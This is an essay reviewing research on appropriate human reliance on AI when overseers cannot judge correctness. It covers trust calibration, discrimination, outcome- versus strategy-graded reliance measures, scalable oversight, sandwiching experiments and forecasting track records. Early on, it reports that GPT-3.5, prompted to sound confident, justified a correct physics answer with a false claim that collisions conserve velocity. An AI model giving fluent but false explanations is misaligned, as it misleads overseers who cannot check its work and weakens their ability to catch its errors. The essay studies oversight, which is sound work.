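# Appropriate reliance on AI when overseers cannot evaluate the task

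## Trust, reliance and the overseer who knows less than the AI

Appropriate reliance on AI, a common goal in research on human-AI interaction, means acting on an AI's output when it is right and declining to act on it when it is wrong. The idea grew out of work on autopilots and factory controllers, and researchers now apply it to systems that answer questions and recommend decisions. It assumes that people can tell right outputs from wrong ones at least some of the time. That assumption is weakest when the AI is better at the task than the person who has to approve its work.

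In one question from an experiment by Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, a 1.5 kg cart runs into a stationary 0.5 kg cart and sticks to it. Right after the collision, do the two carts have the same velocity, kinetic energy, mass or linear momentum? GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, picked velocity and wrote a paragraph explaining why. The participant then had to estimate how likely the model was to be right.

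Somebody who remembers school physics can check the answer without the model's explanation, since two objects stuck together have to move together. Other participants have only the explanation to go on, and it can be unreliable. In one version, for which the researchers had told the model to sound confident, it justified its correct answer by claiming that collisions conserve velocity, when they actually conserve momentum. A physicist would notice the error, but a participant who doesn't know physics would find the explanation as plausible as a correct one.

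That participant is an overseer, a person who accepts, rejects, corrects or scores what an AI produces. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but people with far more training now face the same problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a 2026 model, reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. Most mathematicians would struggle to tell which 2% of its answers were wrong.

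### The advice-taking experiment

Much of the evidence on reliance comes from experiments in which a participant sees a case, the AI recommends an answer, the participant decides, and the experimenter marks the decision against an answer key. Researchers call this a judge-advisor system, with the person as judge and the AI as advisor. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 such studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively. Twenty of them used a sequential procedure, which usually means that participants commit to an answer, see the advice and then decide again. If participants see the advice straight away, the experimenter can't easily distinguish those who followed the AI from those who would have given the same answer anyway. Twenty of the 22 studies recruited novices, and seven used a simulated AI.

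The experimenter can then compare three performances: the person alone, the AI alone, and both together. Steyvers and colleagues measured the AI alone and both together on multiple-choice questions from school and professional exams. Participants averaged 51% with help from GPT-3.5, which scored 52% alone, and 45% with help from Google's PaLM2, which scored 47% alone. The researchers did not test these participants unaided, but they cite an earlier finding that people without specialist knowledge get about 35% of similar questions right. The AI's help therefore probably raised people's scores considerably, but only to about the AI's own level.

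Participants went along with the model in 82% of their responses. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, slightly less often than the model, which was right on 39% of the same questions.

Calculating any of this requires ground truth, an answer key that the experimenter has and the participant lacks, against which outputs are scored as right or wrong. This is an ordinary feature of psychology experiments and easy to overlook. But an overseer at work has no experimenter who knows the answers, and if the AI is good enough, there may be nobody who could write the key.

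### Trust and reliance

These experiments measure reliance, which is the behaviour of acting on an AI's output. Trust is an attitude, and a person can have one without the other. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review from which researchers still take their definitions, describes trust as roughly the expectation that a system will help you reach your goals when you are uncertain and have something to lose. In this account, beliefs about the system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and that intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow.

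Circumstances often keep reliance from matching trust. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. Raees and Papangelis mention the reverse, a person who distrusts a system but has to rely on it anyway. Self-confidence also matters. Lee and See report that operators with little confidence in their own manual control were more inclined to leave things to the automatic controller. An overseer who cannot do the task starts out in that position, so a high rate of acceptance is only weak evidence that they trust the AI, since they may have nothing else to go on.

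Over-reliance is accepting wrong output, and under-reliance is rejecting correct output. Researchers have built competing formal measures on these two errors, but even the plain definitions depend on which answer is correct. Suppose two participants who know no physics each read an equally fluent paragraph and accept its answer. One paragraph argues for "velocity", which is correct, and the other for "linear momentum", which is wrong. Only the second participant has over-relied, although both accepted the answer for the same reasons.

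A person can also score well on a task without using any judgement, by accepting everything from a highly accurate system. Raees and Papangelis point this out and don't count it as appropriate reliance, because the person is merely complying.

### Automation whose failures people could see

The two errors are older than AI assistants. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley sorted people's dealings with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. By misuse they meant over-reliance, which leads operators to monitor a system badly. By disuse they meant neglecting or underusing it, commonly because its alarms have gone off falsely too often. (Abuse was the fault of designers and managers who automated a job without much thought for the people left to run it.)

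Lee and See proposed reducing both misuse and disuse of automation by matching people's trust to what the automation can do. Too much trust leads to misuse and too little leads to disuse. Trust that matches the system's capabilities is calibrated, and calibrated trust is still how the goal is usually stated.

Research on trust in automation began in settings where failures tended to become visible. One of Lee and See's examples is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours. The crew didn't intervene, and the ship ran aground, which made the failure obvious even to people with no expertise in navigation. Failures were also visible in laboratory studies, where operators ran simulated plants and lost trust in the automatic controller when it developed a fault. If the fault passed, their trust recovered gradually. If it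 lasted, their trust kept falling until they understood the fault and learned to work around it. A simple equation for how trust changes over time accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' reliance, which is impressive for psychology and was possible because the operators could see the faults and react to them.

Lee and See write that trust in automation is "largely based on observation" of how it behaves. They add that direct observation is often impractical, so people use a display instead, and that trust is useful partly because it can replace supervision when nobody can watch. They also list grounds for trust besides a track record, such as understanding how a system works, knowing what its designers meant it for, and hearing about it from others. People trust engineers they have never met, for example, because of the education and regulation behind the profession.

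So their framework can still apply when an overseer can no longer see errors. But reputation and regulation mostly pass on what somebody else found by checking, so it would be a mistake to treat them as independent substitutes for observation.

Lee and See describe a process in which people rely on a system, see how it performs, and adjust their trust, which changes how much they rely on it next time. When nobody checks the system's work, this process can raise trust when it should lower it. Operators also monitor automation less often when they trust it highly, so their trust may keep growing despite occasional faults. If an AI's wrong answers look just like its right ones, the overseer counts every error they miss as another success.

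### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose the overseer knows from a reliable record that an adviser is right nine times in ten. Her trust is calibrated, meaning that her estimate of the adviser's reliability matches its average reliability. If the adviser gives her a hundred answers, about ten will be wrong, but she can't tell which ones from the average alone. If she accepts everything, she over-relies about ten times. If she decides that ninety per cent trust means rejecting ten answers, and picks them at random, she will on average reject nine correct answers and one wrong one.

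The overseer lacks discrimination, the ability to tell the AI's correct outputs from its wrong ones case by case. Calibration doesn't provide it. If a model is right 60% of the time, someone who places 0.6 confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated but can't use that confidence to sort the right answers from the wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes the same point about a model's confidence in its own answers.

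Moderate discrimination doesn't help much either. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and a middling ability to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. To cut the error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model also had to withhold 52% of its correct answers.

(Lee and See have a related term, resolution, for how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. An operator who trusts a good controller much more than a mediocre one has good resolution, and may still have no idea which of the good controller's actions is the mistake.)

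Steyvers and colleagues measured discrimination as how often participants gave a randomly chosen correct answer from the model a higher probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60, while the models' internal confidence, taken from the probabilities they assigned to possible answers, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The models' probabilities therefore contained some information about which answers were wrong, but very little of it reached the participants. Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

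The study used quiz questions and old models, so the figure of 0.6 can't be assumed to hold for current systems. Another result seems more likely to last. The researchers also had the models write explanations that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", then selected the trials in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. On those trials, participants were better at telling the AI's correct answers from its incorrect ones. But their accuracy did not improve on the multiple-choice questions, where they also had to give their own answer and where suspecting that the AI was wrong was little help without a better one.

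### When the overseer trains the AI

People who train and evaluate models face the same difficulty. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to keep supervision reliable when the AI is more capable than its supervisors. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes this supervision as the labels, reward signals or critiques from which a model learns what counts as good work. Google DeepMind calls scalable oversight "amplified oversight", and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets the goal that the signal should be as good as if a human overseer understood all the reasons behind an output and could reflect on it without limit. The paper gives the example of a person trying to judge how good a move is by AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. Someone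 who over-relies on an AI when taking advice gets a decision wrong, but when scoring outputs for training, they reward the wrong answer and make similar ones more likely.

Bowman and colleagues also describe a way to study this problem while experts can still check the answers. They took the design, called sandwiching, from a proposal by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. The model's knowledge of the task falls between that of non-experts and that of experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts mark the result at the end.

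A small first trial used existing answer keys in place of the experts. Participants answered exam questions and questions about 5,000-word stories, with five minutes per story. Unaided, they got 57% of the exam questions and 49% of the story questions right. When they could question a chat assistant, their scores rose by up to 36 percentage points and were about 10 points higher than the assistant's own. They did clearly better than the participants in the cart experiment, perhaps because they could question the model and test it for consistency, while the others read a single explanation. However, the results come from only four people per task, after the researchers excluded one unusually high scorer from each group.

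And someone still needed the answer key to know that the method had worked. Can an overseer who can't tell whether an AI is right follow the instruction to rely on it when it is right and not when it is wrong? If not, what should that overseer aim for instead?

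## Appropriate reliance defined by outcomes

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives a strict form of the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which requires a person to follow the AI's recommendations if and only if they are correct. On yes-or-no questions, a person who did this would get every answer right, because rejecting a wrong "yes" leaves only "no".

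Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this outcome-graded reliance, since the verdict on the person depends on whether the AI turned out to be right. (They prefer strategy-graded reliance, which depends on whether the AI was expected to do better than the person.)

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, tried to separate good judgement from agreement that would have happened anyway. According to Raees and Papangelis, they define appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on that distinction. Telling them apart isn't enough, because some quiz participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment could sense that an answer was doubtful but had no better one to give.

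For appropriate reliance, Schemmer and colleagues also require complementarity, which means that the person and the AI together outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. This standard is much harder to meet than outperforming the person alone. Because it measures the team's overall performance, it can't establish whether any particular decision was appropriate.

### The eight cases

In sequential experiments, participants answer both before and after seeing the advice. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight cases. Raees and Papangelis compare how three schools of research label these cases, much as Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) had done in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*.

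| Person's first answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | not counted | detrimental reliance |
| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | not counted | beneficial under-reliance |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance | incorrect self-reliance | detrimental self-reliance |
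| wrong | right | right | appropriate reliance | correct AI reliance | beneficial over-reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | incorrect AI reliance | detrimental over-reliance |
| right | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | correct self-reliance | beneficial self-reliance |
| right | right | wrong | under-reliance | not counted | detrimental under-reliance |
| right | right | right | appropriate reliance | not counted | beneficial reliance |

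The traditional labels depend only on the AI's advice and the person's final answer, so they ignore the person's initial answer. Schemmer and colleagues introduced the appropriateness view, which leaves out the four cases in which the person and the AI initially agree. If the person then keeps their answer, nobody can tell whom they relied on. If they switch to an answer that contradicts both the AI and their own initial answer, reliance probably had little to do with the change.

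Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) developed the dominance view in *AI Shall Have No Dominion* to measure how far a technology sways people's judgement, for better or worse. In this view, over-reliance can be beneficial. For example, a doctor might overlook a fracture, see that the AI has found it, and change her mind. This is appropriate reliance in the traditional view but beneficial over-reliance in the dominance view. Anyone comparing rates of "over-reliance" across papers therefore has to check which cases each paper counted.

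The labels also fit yes-or-no questions better than questions with many options. If there are five possible answers, a person can reject the AI's wrong answer and pick a different wrong one. All three entries are then "wrong", so the traditional label is over-reliance, even though the person rejected the advice.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) builds theorems on the same eight cases and lists a bias that makes each one more likely. Automation bias, for instance, can lead people to give up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, and aversion to algorithms can lead them to keep a right answer when the AI is wrong. So a person who dislikes taking advice from machines will sometimes be scored as relying appropriately because of that dislike, whether or not they noticed anything wrong with the advice.

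Researchers have not settled on one scheme. Raees and Papangelis searched two databases for work published since 2018 and narrowed 729 results to 22 studies. Ten used the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. Studies using the traditional view tend to be older, since the other two views date only from 2023. Nearly all the studies tested novices. They averaged about 309 participants and used tasks such as identifying birds, solving mazes and approving loans. Most findings from these measures therefore concern people without special expertise, working on questions that the experimenter could mark.

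### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues turn the four cases they keep into two ratios:

Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the right answer, out of all cases where the person was initially wrong and the AI was right.

Relative self-reliance is the fraction of cases in which the person kept the right answer, counting only cases where the person was initially right and the AI was wrong.

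Both run from 0 to 1, and a person who scored 1 on both would have resolved every disagreement correctly.

A person answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 60 right, while an AI gets 80 right. If their errors are independent, both are right on 48 questions, both are wrong on 8, only the AI is right on 32, and only the person is right on 12. Suppose the person then switches to the AI's answer on 24 of the 32 questions where they should, and keeps their own on 9 of the 12 where they should. Both ratios are 0.75. If the person never changes an answer the AI agrees with, their final score is 48 + 24 + 9 = 81, one more than the AI's.

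A person who accepted all of the AI's advice would have had a relative AI reliance of 1, a relative self-reliance of 0 and a score of 80. Accuracy barely distinguishes these two people, although only one of them exercised judgement, which is a good reason for having separate ratios.

(Cabitza and colleagues use odds ratios instead. As Casolin and colleagues write it out, the measure of automation bias divides the odds that the person gives up a right answer for wrong advice by the odds that they keep it. In the example the person gave up 3 right answers and kept 9, out of 100 questions, so the result is 3/97 ÷ 9/91, or about 0.31. A value above 1 would mean that the AI misled the person more often than the person resisted.)

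Schemmer and colleagues tested their ratios on 200 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each participant classified 16 reviews, saw the AI's verdict after each answer and could then revise it. Participants in the basic condition were right 55.5% of the time without advice, barely above chance, and 53.9% of the time with it. Their relative AI reliance was about 30% and their relative self-reliance about 72%.

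When participants disagreed with the AI, they kept their first answer 72% of the time if it was right and 70% of the time if it was wrong. These similar rates suggest that they mostly stuck to their first answer whether or not the advice was right, though the researchers took the 72% as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice. If a person switches at a fixed rate regardless of the quality of the advice, the share of right answers they keep and the share of wrong answers they change will add up to about 1, and here they add up to 1.01.

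Another group saw highlights on the words that most influenced the AI's verdict. Their relative AI reliance was 39% and their relative self-reliance was 69%, for a sum of 108%. So the highlights may have helped them tell correct advice from incorrect advice slightly better, mainly by making them more willing to accept correct advice. Neither group reached complementarity.

Relative self-reliance has a further weakness when people can't do the task. Someone who flips a coin for every review and ignores the AI will get about half of their first answers right and keep all of those, so their relative self-reliance will be a perfect 1. A correct first answer counts the same in the ratio whether it came from knowledge or luck.

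Asking for a first answer can also change how people behave. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have become attached to their initial answers, which would help explain why they so rarely switched. Schoeffer and colleagues instead study decisions in which people see the AI's recommendation from the start, partly for this reason and partly because many real decisions work that way.

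### As the AI gets better

The hotel-review AI was 86% accurate, but the researchers chose the reviews so that each participant saw eight correct verdicts and eight wrong ones. They needed enough wrong verdicts to measure how people dealt with them, and finding enough errors gets harder as the AI improves.

Suppose an AI is 99% accurate, a person is 60% accurate, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases, the AI would be wrong on about 10, and an experimenter could measure relative self-reliance only on the 6 or so of those that the person got right. Relative AI reliance would be measured on about 396 cases, where the AI was right and the person was wrong.

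With 396 cases, a ratio of 75% has a margin of error of about four percentage points. With six cases, someone who kept their own answer in four would have a relative self-reliance of 67%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 96%. If participants saw only 16 cases each, as in the hotel experiment, fewer than one in ten would have even one case where they were right and the AI was wrong. Relative self-reliance, which measures whether people catch the AI's mistakes, is therefore least precise for the most accurate systems.

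In practice, people's errors are rarely independent of the AI's. If the questions the AI gets wrong are also the hardest for people, there will be fewer than 6 cases to measure. If the person knows something the AI doesn't, there could be more than 6, but no more than 10, because the AI makes only 10 mistakes.

The standard also becomes very hard to meet. According to Schemmer and colleagues, the team beats the AI only if the person correctly rejects its advice more often than they wrongly reject it. Even someone who caught all 6 errors could reject correct advice in at most 5 of the 396 cases where their own first answer was wrong.

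Experimenters can get around the shortage of errors by including extra ones, but then they are testing people on a worse AI than the one in use. Accepting every verdict from an 86% accurate AI is sensible for someone who can't tell which verdicts are right. In the hotel experiment, doing the same would have produced a score of 50% and a relative self-reliance of zero. Experimenters also have to know which answers are errors before they can include extra ones.

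### The case against grading by outcomes

Fok and Weld first object that nobody can know whether reliance was appropriate until the outcome is known. They ask whether it was inappropriate to see the best doctor in the world if the treatment happened to go badly. They also point out that the definition can classify identical cases differently. Suppose two people with exactly the same details apply for a loan and the AI predicts that both will repay, but one defaults. By this definition, a loan officer who followed the AI both times relied on it appropriately in one case and inappropriately in the other.

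In their next example, a person has been right 60% of the time on some task and an AI 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, they should obviously follow the AI. About once in 100,000 cases the AI will be wrong, and the person will then have over-relied by the outcome-based definition, even though rejecting the advice would have been foolish.

The complaint about timing seems to me the weaker of the two as an objection to measurement, since most tests are marked afterwards.

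The complaint about identical cases is much stronger against using the definition to guide a decision. It applies to decisions that involve chance, such as loans, and also to physics problems. Two identical physics problems have the same answer, but two answers can look identical to a person who doesn't know the subject. The participants who accepted "velocity" and "linear momentum" on the strength of equally fluent explanations were in much the same position as the loan officer.

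Fok and Weld's remaining example concerns skill. Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 categories. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. Their AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations show both of them exactly when it is correct. They accept its answer in those cases and classify the other images themselves. Avery can expect to score 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%, and Blake 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%. By the outcome-based definition, both rely almost perfectly, because rejecting a wrong AI answer counts as appropriate even when Blake replaces it with another wrong answer.

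Fok and Weld conclude that researchers should grade the strategy, or drop the term "appropriate reliance" and look at overall performance. The example doesn't quite establish that, because Avery and Blake are equally good at using the AI, and a measure of reliance arguably ought to give them the same score. The mistake would be to treat that score as a measure of how good their decisions are.

### A measure for the experimenter

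The best defence of outcome grading is that it was meant as a research tool, not as advice. Counting correct answers is a reasonable way to grade an exam, even though it doesn't help students find those answers. Schemmer and colleagues present their ratios as a way to describe what happened in an experiment and to guide the design of better AI advisers. They expect nobody to score 1 on both ratios in practice, because some of an AI's errors follow no pattern that a person could detect. If all its errors were like that, they say, people should follow their own judgment or the AI's, whichever is more accurate on average.

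Used this way, the measures show differences that accuracy alone does not. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine an AI that is right 70% of the time and people who accept half of its recommendations at random, which gives them an accuracy of 50%. Two kinds of explanation each raise accuracy to 60%. With the first, people accept only 30% of the recommendations, all of them correct. With the second, they accept 90%, including every incorrect one. The first explanation helps people spot errors, while the second mostly makes them more compliant, even though the final accuracy is the same.

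This defence works as long as only the experimenter uses the measure. But researchers often make outcome-graded reliance the goal for the person using the AI too. Schoeffer and colleagues, for example, write that the person needs to accept correct recommendations and override the rest. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues that the usual definition lacks a proper statistical basis, and proposes one that separates how often people follow the AI from how well they can tell cases apart.

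Experimenters must know the correct answers to measure reliance this way, because every row of the eight-case table begins with whether the person was right, and both ratios count right and wrong answers. In the hotel experiment, they knew which reviews were fake because crowd workers had written them for an earlier project. A bank can wait to see whether a borrower repays, but it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Campagner and colleagues write that ground truth can come from validation or from expert consensus. Raees and Papangelis note that the output of generative AI often has no fixed ground truth, while researchers have mostly used these measures on tasks with a set of possible answers and one correct choice.

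Expert consensus becomes a poor answer key once the AI is more accurate than the experts. Suppose the earlier 1,000 cases are yes-or-no questions and the experts are right 95% of the time, with errors independent of the AI's and the person's. The 99% accurate AI's answers will differ from the key on about 59 questions, and the AI will be right on about 50 of them. On about 26 of the 59, the 60% accurate person's answer will match the key. The experimenter measures relative self-reliance on these 26 cases, but the person is wrong in about 20 of them (author's own calculation). A person who kept their answer in those 20 cases would be credited with catching AI mistakes, when they had rejected correct answers.

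## Appropriate reliance defined by policy

Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance to outcome-graded reliance. Under a strategy-graded definition, people rely on an AI appropriately if they accept its recommendation when it is more likely than they are to be right, and reject it otherwise. They no longer need to know the right answer to do this, but they do need to know whether the AI is more likely to be right than they are.

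Fok and Weld list four kinds of information that could help: how often the person and the AI have been right, the features of the case, the AI's recommendation, and its explanation.

### From past performance to explanations

Suppose a trainee doctor and an AI both judge whether X-rays show a fracture. The trainee is right 60% of the time and the AI 80%, and the trainee knows these two figures and nothing else. Her best policy is to follow the AI every time, which makes her right 80% of the time. If she follows it on only some X-rays, she has to choose them without knowing where it is likely to be wrong. Following it on a random half would make her right 70% of the time.

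Past performance alone can't produce complementarity, because the trainee's expected accuracy with the AI is a weighted average of her accuracy working alone and the AI's accuracy, which can't exceed the higher of the two.

(Numerical estimates are an exception, because people can average them. If the trainee guesses from an X-ray that a child is 9, the AI guesses 12, and the child is 11, the average of 10.5 is closer than either guess. Always averaging can beat both, provided their errors often fall on opposite sides of the truth.)

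Taking the features of a case into account can improve on this. Fok and Weld give the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which is usually accurate but can go wrong in snow, so experienced photographers override it in those conditions. Suppose the trainee learns that the AI is often wrong on images from an old X-ray machine. Of 1,000 images, 800 come from a new machine, where the AI is right 90% of the time, and 200 come from the old one, where it is right 40% of the time. The trainee is right 60% of the time on both. If she follows the AI on the new machine's images and her own judgement on the old one's, she gets 720 + 120 = 840 right, 40 more than the AI alone.

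The AI's recommendation can also help indicate whether it is right. If the AI almost never reports a fracture that isn't there, the trainee can accept every "fracture" answer and examine only the images it labels "clear". But examining those images herself helps only if she does better on them than the AI. If 90% of its "clear" answers are right and she would be right on 60% of the same images, she should accept the AI's answer on those too, even though she knows they include almost all of its mistakes.

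Fok and Weld think explanations rarely add anything to this unless they let the person verify the answer. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Ziyang Guo and colleagues argue that explanations would add nothing for an ideal reasoner because they only rework information already in the case and the recommendation, though real people may still need the help.

People may also misjudge how accurate they are compared with the AI, which Fok and Weld acknowledge can lower the team's performance. Their definition doesn't settle whether someone who rejects good advice out of sincere overconfidence has relied appropriately.

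### The ideal decision-maker

Guo and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing real people with an ideally rational decision-maker. In their framework, the decision-maker sees the case, the AI's answer and the person's own unaided answer, then picks one of the two answers. A person's reliance level is the share of disagreements in which they pick the AI's answer.

The ideal decision-maker knows how likely each adviser is to be right, given the case and both answers, and always picks the better bet. The appropriate reliance level is whatever share of disagreements this policy settles in the AI's favour. Anyone above that level over-relies, and anyone below it under-relies. To find out what mistakes cost, Guo and colleagues calculate three scores:

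- The rational baseline is the ideal decision-maker's expected score without looking at individual cases, which means choosing one adviser for all of them. It equals the score of the better adviser, so a person who beats it has achieved complementarity.
- The rational benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's expected score after seeing each case and both answers. Nobody who has to choose between the two answers can expect to do better.
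- The mis-reliant benchmark is the best expected score at a real person's reliance level. If the person sided with the AI in half of the disagreements, the ideal decision-maker has to do so too, but picks the half where the AI has the greatest advantage.

The gap between baseline and benchmark is the most that the person and the AI can gain by working together. Guo and colleagues express two losses as multiples of that gap:

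Reliance loss = (rational benchmark − mis-reliant benchmark) ÷ gap

Discrimination loss = (mis-reliant benchmark − person's actual score) ÷ gap

Reliance loss comes from siding with the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss from siding with it in the wrong cases.

In the X-ray example, the baseline is 800 correct answers, the benchmark is 840 and the gap is 40. Assume that the machine is the only useful clue and that, for each machine, the trainee's errors are independent of the AI's. They will then disagree on 440 images, 336 from the new machine and 104 from the old one. The ideal decision-maker sides with the AI on all 336 and never on the 104, so the appropriate reliance level is 336/440, or 76%. Here is how four trainees would do (author's own calculation):

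| How the trainee settles disagreements | Reliance level | Correct answers | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By which machine took the image | 76% | 840 | 0 | 0 |
| For the AI in a random 76% | 76% | 753 | 0 | 2.2 |
| For the AI in a random half | 50% | 700 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Always for the AI | 100% | 800 | 1 | 0 |

The trainee who sides with the AI in 76% of disagreements, chosen at random, has exactly the appropriate reliance level, but she gets 47 fewer answers right than if she had accepted all of the AI's answers.

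The trainee who always sides with the AI over-relies by Guo and colleagues' definition, because 100% is more than 76%. But if nobody has told her about the old machine, she is doing exactly what Fok and Weld's rule requires. The two differ because the ideal decision-maker understands everything in the image and the trainee doesn't. The benchmark measures how much somebody could gain from the information on the screen, so it can't establish that this trainee should have acted differently given what she knew.

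### Two experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to an experiment by Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in which people answered four-option questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools. The experimenters made the AI about as accurate as the participants so that each could contribute. One group saw only the AI's recommendations, and three others also saw different kinds of explanation.

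All four groups outperformed both the AI alone and people alone, but the explanations did not significantly improve performance. Bansal and colleagues suspected that people over-relied on the AI, because explanations raised scores when the AI was right and lowered them when it was wrong.

The reanalysis confirmed that participants sided with the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have. But the mis-reliant benchmark was very close to the rational benchmark, so correcting their reliance level would have improved their performance little. Most of the loss was discrimination loss, and participants achieved only a small part of the possible improvement from baseline to benchmark. Warning them to trust the AI less would hardly have helped, because they needed to know which answers to distrust.

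By contrast, in an earlier experiment on fake hotel reviews by Lai and Tan (2019), the AI was consistently better than the participants, who fell short of the baseline in every condition. Even the ideal decision-maker gained only slightly from having the participants' answers as well as the AI's.

Guo and colleagues also found a smaller discrimination loss among participants who knew the AI's accuracy than among those who saw a heatmap of influential words. Those who knew the accuracy also accepted the AI's verdicts most often, and discrimination loss has to shrink towards zero as acceptance approaches 100%, as it does for the last trainee in the table. That seems a likelier explanation than the one Guo and colleagues suggest, which is that the accuracy figure helped people tell cases apart. It's hard to see how a single overall figure could do that.

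### Which record applies?

To calculate the benchmark, researchers have to estimate how likely each adviser is to be right on a given kind of case, which is difficult when every case is a different piece of text. If they treat each text as its own category, the simulated decision-maker in effect learns which adviser turned out to be right and picks that one, so the researchers are again grading outcomes instead of strategies. Guo and colleagues use the result of this method as an upper bound. For a lower bound, they group similar cases, find the better adviser for each group, and test the result on data they had held back. Their main conclusions held with both bounds.

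An overseer has to group cases too, usually with much less data. An X-ray of a child's wrist from the old machine can be grouped with all X-rays, all images from that machine, or all children's wrists. The AI's past accuracy may differ across these groups. The group used to estimate a probability is called a reference class. Cases in a narrower class resemble the new case more closely, but there are fewer of them. If the AI has read ten children's wrists from the old machine and got six right, its true accuracy on them could plausibly be from 26% to 88%.

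Each of those past cases also needs a known answer, because without one there is no record. The overseer doesn't have to produce the answer, and it can arrive late.

### A good record as evidence

Strategy-graded reliance is purely comparative. If a doctor would identify a rare disease 20% of the time and an AI 30% of the time, the rule favours the AI, but it would be rash to start a dangerous treatment based on either one's diagnosis alone.

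Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, ask when a patient, manager or regulator has good reason to accept what a person and an AI produce together. They start from reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Here the process is the whole interaction, including how the person consults the AI. Complementarity means that the person and the AI together outperform either one alone, and a past record of it is evidence that the process is reliable. They call complementarity "evidential rather than constitutive", meaning that it supports a claim of reliability but isn't what makes the process reliable.

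Complementarity, in which a person and an AI do better together than either does alone, is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. A person who always defers to a perfect AI follows a very reliable process, even though no team can outperform that AI. A bad doctor and a bad AI could do better together than apart and still usually be wrong. So Ferrario and colleagues also ask whether the system works under the conditions in which people will use it, whether its users are trained, and whether anyone tracks errors and updates. This evidence is defeasible, meaning that later findings, a software update, or a change in the cases or in users' habits can weaken or overturn it.

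They also weigh the errors prevented against the time spent. The trainee who went by the machine prevented 40 errors by reading 200 images herself. At six minutes an image, that is 20 hours of work, or two errors prevented per hour. They call the gain efficient if this rate exceeds a minimum that the hospital sets.

In one of their examples, a mathematics student called Jack uses an unreliable chatbot for his exercises and checks its work against textbooks and lecture notes. His classmate Lloyd has forgotten his homework and asks Jack for the answers. Lloyd has some reason to accept them, because Jack's method has worked before. An advantage of the account is that it explains how Lloyd can reasonably rely on work he hasn't evaluated, but in this example Jack has evaluated it. If neither of them could spot the chatbot's mistakes, Lloyd would need a record of how well the method had worked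 from somebody who could, or from exercises a teacher had later marked.

### Forecasts, which time will mark

Forecasting suits a policy-based definition unusually well. Even experts cannot check a forecast when it is made, but the outcome eventually becomes known. A record of hundreds of forecasts and their outcomes is strong evidence of how good the forecasts are, though a single outcome reveals little about a forecast of 70%.

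One can judge a forecaster's record only by comparing it with other forecasters' records, because questions vary in difficulty. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a 2026 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that a perfect hit rate is unimpressive if the questions are like whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Strategy-graded reliance calls for this comparison between forecasters.

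Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs such a contest between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots. Wilson (2026) reports the bots' scores against the professionals in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The bots scored −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024, −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The last gap is much too small to show that either team was better (p = 0.935). The team behind ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI models with elite human forecasters, likewise concluded in 2026 that the models had probably caught up.

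In mid-2025, then, anyone choosing between the two teams had good reason to follow the professionals. By the following spring that reason had almost disappeared, but people could learn this only after enough questions had resolved, and the track record of a fast-improving AI always includes results from its weaker predecessors.

The choice of reference class matters here too. In the summer contest, AI forecasters were either level with the professionals or, if one counts all 274 bots as a team, well behind them with a score of −12.08. Anyone who wanted to rely on the better team would have had to choose its members in advance. Wilson also reports that four of the ten professionals, ranked individually, beat every bot.

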